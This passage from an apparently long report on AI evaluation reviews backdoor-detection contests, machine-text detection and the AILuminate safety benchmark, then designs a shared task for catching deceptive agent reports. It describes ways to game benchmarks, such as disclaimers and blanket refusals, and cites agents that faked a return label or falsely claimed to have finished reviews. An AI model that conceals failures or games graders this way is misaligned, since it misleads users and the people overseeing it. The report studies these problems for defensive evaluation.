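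Teams did very well on one metric and badly on the other. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by one of the participants, reports a best run that produced the outputs with a success rate of 0.987 but had a recall of only 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers had a recall of 0.14, because short phrases often share a few words by chance. Three standard methods did slightly worse than the random sentences.

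The winning approaches had found different phrases that led to the same outputs. An attacker could use such a phrase, but finding one is poor evidence that somebody planted a backdoor, since a search may also find phrases that push a clean model into a harmful output. Averaging the two metrics for the best run would give 0.58 and hide the near-total failure to recover the real triggers.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar top recall scores, about 0.16, and questions whether recovering the triggers is feasible at all. It also suggests that the organisers may have deliberately made the problem easier than it could be. A buyer would have less information, as nobody would tell them the harmful outputs or even that the model had a backdoor. The 2023 task contained no clean models, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

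Results from the two years can't be compared to measure progress, because the organisers changed both the kind of model and the task. If they had kept a few image classifiers from 2022, they could have measured progress on image classifiers, but not on language models.

### NIST GenAI: writers against detectors

NIST's GenAI pilot, launched in April 2024, set two groups of teams against each other. Generator teams built systems that read about 25 news articles on a topic and wrote a summary of up to 250 words. Detector teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones, without the articles, and scored each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be machine-written.

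*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 172 groups and individuals registered, but only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. Scores appeared on a public leaderboard that NIST updated automatically.

| Detector round | Detector teams | Submissions | Machine summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 |
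| 3 | 6 | 160, plus one by NIST | 1,503 | 180 |

In the first round, NIST generated all the machine summaries itself, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later rounds added summaries from the generator teams, who were trying to fool the detectors. NIST left out cases in which a team's detector judged summaries from the same team's generator.

The main metric was AUC. NIST also reported Brier scores, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the correct answer, where the correct answer is 1 for a machine summary and 0 for a human one. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. One first-round detector had an AUC of 0.968 against GPT-4, but its Brier score on the human summaries was 0.234. It usually scored machine summaries higher than human ones, but its scores for the human summaries were hardly more accurate than a constant 0.5.

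Results varied widely between generator-detector pairs. Some generators fooled most detectors, while a few detectors caught nearly all the generators. Iyer and colleagues found that AUCs were generally closer to 1 in later rounds, which they interpret as a sign that detectors improved.

But the teams and summaries also changed between rounds. Five of the 11 detector teams had dropped out by the third round, and one team made 92 of that round's submissions. The third test did repeat all 270 of the generator teams' summaries from the second. If weaker teams left, or the new summaries were easier to detect, AUCs could have risen even if the detectors were no better.

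One team's results are stronger evidence because it entered only one detector in each round, so it couldn't have picked the best of many entries. The team's AUC against GPT-4 rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third. In the third round it had an AUC of at least 0.995 against about half of the generator teams' entries, with very low Brier scores. The test grew from 10 topics to 45 between those rounds, so some of the gain may have come from the change in topics.

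Even the largest test has too few human summaries to measure the low false alarm rates that many practical uses need. At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag only about two of the 180, too few for a precise estimate. NIST also reported the share of machine text that detectors caught at a false alarm rate of 10%, but a school using that setting on essays would accuse one honest student in ten. All the texts were news summaries, and Iyer and colleagues warn that detectors may have favoured the language of these human writers.

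NIST has added a third role, the "prompter", to its 2026 text challenge. Its programme schedule listed a challenge on image watermarks for October 2026, followed by contests on images and audio for which NIST had not yet set dates.

### AILuminate: grading chatbots on hidden prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, runs AILuminate with support from the AI Verify Foundation. The benchmark tests how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons, privacy and specialised advice. Each chatbot gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and in each category.

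*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request, but keeps the official set secret. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

Each category has 1,000 official prompts. A chatbot that fails on 1% of all prompts has 120 failures overall but an average of only ten per category, so the category results are much less precise. The prompts also aren't fully independent, because suppliers could write some of them as variants of a common starting point.

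The AILuminate benchmark has detailed written rules for what counts as a failure, but some are easy to satisfy without making a chatbot safer. An answer with medical or financial advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer anywhere, even if the advice is wrong. A developer could therefore improve its grade by training a chatbot to end every such answer with "please consult a professional". The benchmark also counts only unacceptable answers to risky prompts, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well.

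Several language models judge the answers together, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the choice of models secret so that developers can't use the same models to filter their chatbots' answers. But Ghosh and colleagues name several publicly available models that they considered as judges, and filtering with those might work almost as well.

The prompts represent two kinds of user: one who asks directly for something dangerous, and one who adds a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither keeps changing the request until it works, as an expert attacker would, and every test ends after one answer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A good grade therefore shows how a chatbot handles fairly simple requests, but is little evidence of how it would handle determined attackers or long conversations.

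MLCommons is also less independent of the companies it tests than NIST is of speaker recognition teams. The working group that designed the benchmark was open to anyone, and its contributors include employees of Google, Meta and Cohere, all of which develop language models. Their knowledge probably made the test more practical, and wide agreement makes companies more likely to use it. But these employees may find it hard to adopt rules that would fail their employers' products.

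### Ranking detectors and grading models

The table compares the main choices in each case, using the 2023 contest for the Trojan Detection Challenge.

| Choice | TrojAI | Trojan Detection Challenge | NIST GenAI pilot | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under test | Backdoor detectors | Methods of finding triggers | Text generators and detectors | Chatbots |
| Metric | Cross-entropy, later AUC | Match with the real triggers; success in producing the outputs | AUC and Brier scores | Five grades based on unacceptable answers |
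| Test size | 12 to 504 models per detection round | 1,000 triggers in one model | 104 to 1,683 summaries | 12,000 prompts |
| Source of answers | Organisers planted the backdoors | Organisers planted the triggers | NIST knew who or what wrote each summary | Language models, with some human checks |
| Unseen conditions | New triggers and tasks in later rounds | Secret triggers, but in a model that teams could study | New generators in later rounds | New prompts from the same pool |
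| Access | Public scores, with submissions about every 12 hours | Harmful outputs known, most triggers secret | Public leaderboard | Practice prompts on request; official prompts and graders secret |
| Incentives | Research funding and a target score | Rank in a conference contest | Each side tries to beat the other | A grade that customers can understand |

A TrojAI team could change its detector but not the models NIST had withheld, so it had to get better at recognising NIST's backdoors to raise its score. The detector might still rely on some peculiarity of how NIST planted them, but the organisers could expose this by planting the next set differently.

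When the organiser grades the model itself, the developer can change the behaviour that the test measures. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 10% of dangerous requests of every kind. Its developer trains it on AILuminate's practice prompts, and the failure rate drops to 1% on the official prompts but only to 8% on other kinds of request. The test then shows a 90% fall in the failure rate, compared with 20% on those other requests. Keeping the official prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool.

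Grading a model raises other problems that a contest between detectors mostly avoids. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, and the developer may try many private variants and publish the best result. A reliable ranking is also not enough for a company to decide whether to release the model.

TrojAI has the best evidence on whether improvement carried over to new conditions, but it is mixed. One team's detectors became more general from round to round, but none of its earlier detectors did well on the hardest of the three image rounds. The GenAI pilot shows some sign of real improvement against new generators, particularly from the team that submitted one entry per round. The Trojan Detection Challenge can't show improvement because its task changed, and neither can a single version of AILuminate. Even if grades rise in later versions, MLCommons would need to test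 old and new chatbots on kinds of prompt that no developer had practised on to show that the improvement carried over.

NIST could check the GenAI result by running its two publicly available baseline detectors, unchanged, on all three tests to find out whether the later summaries were easier to detect. It can't rerun the teams' old detectors, the way it reran systems in TrojAI, because the teams submitted only their scores.

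## A worked design for a safety shared task

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on errands in simulated shopping, email and payment apps. In one errand, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The agent that faked the label scored higher on task completion.

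An organiser could build a shared task around catching such reports. Each trial would pair the log of an agent's work with its final report to the user. A detector would judge whether the report conceals something the agent did, such as faking a file or stopping halfway. If it does, the report would count as deceptive, whatever the agent intended, and the trial would be a target trial. As in TrojAI, teams could improve their detectors but not change the material they inspect.

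### Costs and metric

Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to clear a false alarm, while a missed deceptive report leads to five hours of repairs on average. A miss is then 20 times as costly as a false alarm. If 0.5% of reports are deceptive, the weight on false alarms in NIST's cost formula is

beta = (1/20) × 0.995 / 0.005 = 9.95

Detectors output log-likelihood ratios, and the organiser applies a threshold of ln(9.95), or about 2.30. The table shows this metric for two invented detectors that each score 100,000 reports, 500 of them deceptive.

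| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Deceptive reports missed | 25 | 100 |
| Honest reports flagged | 4,975 | about 500 |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of honest and deceptive reports | 95% | 90% |
| Normalised cost | 0.05 + 9.95 × 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.20 + 9.95 × 0.005 = 0.25 |

Detector B's detection cost is less than half of detector A's, although B misses four times as many deceptive reports. Accuracy on a balanced test, the main alternative measure, would rank A first.

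B loses its lead to A if deceptive reports make up more than about 1.5% of all reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That is a share of episodes, not sessions, so it doesn't give the frequency the formula needs. The organiser should therefore announce a second setting in advance, with 5% of reports deceptive and a beta of 0.95, and publish costs for both settings. The official ranking would use a beta of 9.95.

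### Size of the test

A good detector might reach a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. By the rule of 30, measuring these rates takes 30 / 0.05 = 600 deceptive reports and 30 / 0.005 = 6,000 honest ones, if all are independent.

Each scenario will be used for several reports, because writing a scenario takes much longer than running an agent on it again. If each scenario yields 20 reports and the correlation between a detector's errors on them is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The final test then needs 1,740 deceptive and 17,400 honest reports, a total of 19,140 from 957 scenarios. This slightly overestimates the number needed, because most scenarios will supply both kinds of report and therefore fewer than 20 of either.

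Using each scenario only once would take just 6,600 reports, but it would also take 6,600 scenarios. The organiser should estimate the correlation in a pilot, because a correlation of 0.3 would give a design effect of 6.7, and the test would then need more than 44,000 reports.

### Labels

A program first lists what the agent did and left undone, using the log and snapshots of the files and accounts that the organiser took before and after the run. People then decide whether the report discloses each important item. An item counts only if the agent had seen evidence of it before writing the report. Zhang and colleagues apply this rule strictly, treating the output of code that an agent runs in one turn as known only from the next turn.

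The program can make mistakes too, so *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends grading a failed run again before calling the agent's claim of success a lie.

Such labels show that a report was misleading, but not that the agent meant to mislead. *MCAIR* (2026) likewise treats a false claim of completion as a mismatch with the record, not as evidence of intent. A good score in this contest would therefore not show that a detector can find strategic deception, for which Smith and colleagues believe we still lack confident labels.

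The main alternative is to have a language model write deceptive and honest examples. Zhang and colleagues did this to supplement types of deception for which they had few real cases. But a detector could learn the model's writing style instead of signs of deception, and real examples may be easy to collect. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models file-review tasks that they could have finished, and put no pressure on them to lie. In 55% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open all the files and either claimed to have reviewed them all or didn't mention that it hadn't.

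The "honest" labels need the most care. If 1% of them are wrong, 174 deceptive reports will count as honest. A perfect detector would flag all 174 and appear to have a false alarm rate of 1%, twice the rate the test is meant to measure. A language model can do the first reading, but people should check every report it labels deceptive. After teams submit, people should also read the reports labeled honest that any detector flagged, much as TREC's assessors read the documents that systems ranked highly. They could then check a random sample of the remaining reports to estimate how many errors are left.

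### Held-out agents and tasks

Teams would develop their detectors on logs from four agent models doing four families of task: document review, coding, email and payments. The organiser would hold out two models from a developer that doesn't appear in the training data, and two families, such as online shopping and server maintenance. The final test would have four parts of equal size:

| | Known tasks | New tasks |
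|---|---|---|
| Known agents | Core condition | Tests transfer to new tasks |
| New agents | Tests transfer to new agents | Tests both at once |

The official score is the average cost over the four parts, with the same threshold for all of them. Splitting all the scenarios at random instead would test detectors only on agents and tasks already used to develop them.

Each part contains 435 deceptive reports, which carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. That is enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%, but not from 5% to 8%.

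### Checks for shortcuts

Agents differ so much in how often they deceive that a detector could do well just by recognising the agent. Among the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception, while Claude Opus 5 had no confirmed cases. The organiser should therefore include ten honest reports for every deceptive one from each agent and each task family. The natural mixture would be more realistic, but a detector could then use the agent's writing style to help predict whether a report is deceptive.

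Many honest reports must also describe failures. Otherwise, a detector could look for unfinished work in the log and ignore the report. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, 152 of the 518 honest reports disclosed an incomplete review, so an organiser could reasonably require a quarter of honest reports to describe failures.

Before release, the organiser should run one baseline given only the log and another given only the report. If the log alone is enough to do well, the test mostly measures whether something went wrong. If the report alone is enough, deceptive reports may share a phrase or a length that has nothing to do with concealment. Log length could also affect one detector that Zhang and colleagues built. It feeds the log through an open model, scores each piece of the agent's text from the model's internal activity and keeps the highest score, so a longer log gives it more chances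 of a high score by luck.

For a stricter check, the organiser can stop an agent just before its final report and have it write that report 20 times. If some versions admit a problem and others hide it, the organiser can pair one of each. The logs in a pair are identical up to the report, so a detector that ignores the report can do no better than chance. This check needs NIST's rule against using one trial to decide another, because comparing the two reports could reveal which one hides the problem.

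### Submissions and later rounds

As in TrojAI, teams would submit software, and the organiser would run it without internet access. Giving teams the logs would be simpler and would let them use commercial models over the internet, but the organiser could then use the logs only once and couldn't rerun old detectors in later years.

Every team would enter a fixed condition, in which they start from the same open model and train it on the same 5,000 labelled reports. An open condition could allow anything else that runs on the organiser's computers.

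For 12 weeks, each team could submit once a week and see its score on a progress set of the same size and kind as the core condition. A single blind submission would leak less information about the data, but teams would learn too slowly from their mistakes. The final test would rank single models and combinations separately, with one entry per team in each ranking.

The organiser would also record enough core material for two more rounds and keep it sealed. These logs would remain usable even if companies withdrew the agents that produced them. Recording them would cost more than repeating the first year's test, but teams would have trained on that test by the later rounds.

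| Data set | Scenarios | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 250 | 5,000 |
| Progress | 240 | 4,800 |
| Final | 957 | 19,140 |
| Core material for two later rounds | 480 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,927 | 38,540 |

### Publication rules

The organiser would publish every result with an uncertainty interval that accounts for some reports sharing a scenario. It would also adopt the rules from NIST's speaker evaluations for naming teams, advertising results and describing systems. A public ranking with prizes might attract more teams and would help companies that want to buy a monitor, but it would discourage teams from trying methods that may fail.

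The organiser should also forbid using the data to compare the agents' honesty, because the organiser chose the ratio of honest to deceptive reports and made it the same for every agent.

After each round, the final test set and its labels would become public, once participants had had time to publish.

### The work involved and who could do it

In the runs by Smyth and colleagues, 45% of reports were honest. At that rate, the organiser would have to run agents about twice for every report it kept, or 77,000 times. At an assumed $2 a run, that would cost about $154,000.

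People's time would cost much more. If each scenario takes half a day to write and test, all 1,927 would take about 4.4 person-years. If two people each spend five minutes on every one of about 6,500 deceptive, flagged or sampled reports, the reading would take another 0.6. Two engineers working for a year would bring the total to seven person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that is $1.4 million, and the whole first round would cost about $1.6 million, not counting the computers that run the detectors. TREC cost about as much per year on average, in 2009 dollars.

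NIST has the most experience with this kind of evaluation. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which tests AI models on data their developers never see and accepts test data from outside groups (NIST, 2026). The programme is still small. It began with three tests and results from one model, and ExecutiveGov reports that all three tests involve image analysis. The programme publishes results by model name, so this contest would need an exception.

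NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, is a weaker candidate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a centre that has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that informally reports to the White House. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, according to the report, and a shared task needs an organiser that can publish.

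The centre's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times its budget. The institute could pay for the scenarios and labels while NIST's testing division ran the sealed evaluation. Companies that sell agents or monitors could advise on realism, but they shouldn't choose the test cases or label them.

### Signs of failure

**A gap between progress and final scores.** Suppose a detector misses 5% of deceptive reports in the progress set and 12% in the core condition. The 7-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The organiser should check how baselines that nobody tuned on the progress set score in both. If the baselines also do worse in the core condition, its scenarios are probably harder. If only the teams' detectors do worse, the teams have probably overfitted to the progress set, and the organiser should replace it and allow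 fewer submissions in the next round.

If a detector's miss rate jumps from 5% to 40% on held-out task families, the organiser should compare its actual detection cost with its minimum detection cost. If the minimum is still low, only the threshold is wrong, and unlabelled logs from the new setting may be enough to correct it. If the minimum is also high, the detector has probably learned features of the old tasks, and the next round should include more varied training tasks and hold out different families. In the meantime, a good average score doesn't justify using the detector on new kinds of work.

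**Old baselines can catch up when retrained.** In the invented results below, a new method appears to cut the cost from 0.45 to 0.26.

| | Last year's training data | This year's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| New method | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the data. The organiser should report this and put more money into collecting data. But before dropping the new method, the organiser should train both methods on a tenth, a half and all of the data to see whether the gap between them grows with more data, as it did for x-vectors.

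### Comparison with NIST's guidance

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the draft with advice for outside evaluators.

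The design follows most of this advice. It defines what it measures before choosing the data, separates development data from the final test, reports uncertainty, and has people check the labels a language model assigns.

The international network proposes using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. This design instead puts 66% of the first round's reports in the final test, because measuring rare errors takes that many. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more.

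The network recommends comparing language-model judges' labels with human judgments on a representative sample, which is not strict enough for this task. If 1% of the honest labels are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain only about five errors, and correcting those would leave the rest in the test. People therefore also have to read the reports that detectors flag. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that errors in one benchmark's answer key made agents look overconfident when they had confidently given correct answers. Wrong labels would do the same to detectors that give confident likelihood ratios.

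The Princeton researchers also support the draft's advice to release transcripts, but doing so conflicts with keeping test logs secret. In this design, the organizers release the logs from the final test after each round but keep the material for later rounds sealed.

The network also advises evaluators to report when a model mentions being tested. In this contest such remarks could be a shortcut for telling honest reports from deceptive ones, so the organiser should check that they are equally common in the logs behind each. There would be too many logs for people to read. NIST's AI centre had the same problem when it searched its own evaluations for cheating. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre gave language models a list of known risks for each benchmark and had them score the transcripts.

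### Grading the agent instead

The international network's guidance leaves out tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An organiser who wants to know how often an agent deceives its users needs both kinds of test and has to change much of the design.

The test can no longer fix the ratio of honest to deceptive reports, because it now measures that ratio. Every run has to count, including those in which the agent refuses the task or the judges can't agree. Smyth and colleagues had only 40 usable runs from Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of 100, because it refused three of the five scenarios. If agents deceive in 0.5% of their reports, the rule of 30 requires 6,000 independent reports from each agent, or 17,400 with the design effect used above.

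The definition of deception also matters more. In 8% of runs in the study by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed to have done a complete review when it hadn't, the lowest rate of the 12 models. But in another 54%, it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Counting both, it misled the user in 62% of runs, the joint fourth-highest rate.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Claude Opus 5 had no confirmed deceptive reports in the errands that Zhang and colleagues set, but it misled the user in 36% of the file reviews. The studies used different criteria and software, so we can't tell how much of this difference came from the tasks. Either result alone is still a poor guide to the agent's general honesty. The organiser should publish a rate for each family of task and run each agent in the software that customers use, as Smyth and colleagues did for the commercial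 models.

Developers could also train their agents on the kinds of task in the test, so the organiser should test each new version on kinds that the developer has never seen. The organiser also has to test the version that the company sells, publish the company's name with the result, and check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Finally, an agent must not gain by hiding a failure. If a benchmark gives one point for completing a task and nothing for failing, an agent loses nothing by falsely claiming success and may fool the grader, as the agent with the fake return label did. The organiser could give zero for an honestly reported failure and minus one for a concealed one. It should still publish the rates of completion and concealment separately, because in a combined score an agent can offset concealed failures by completing more tasks.
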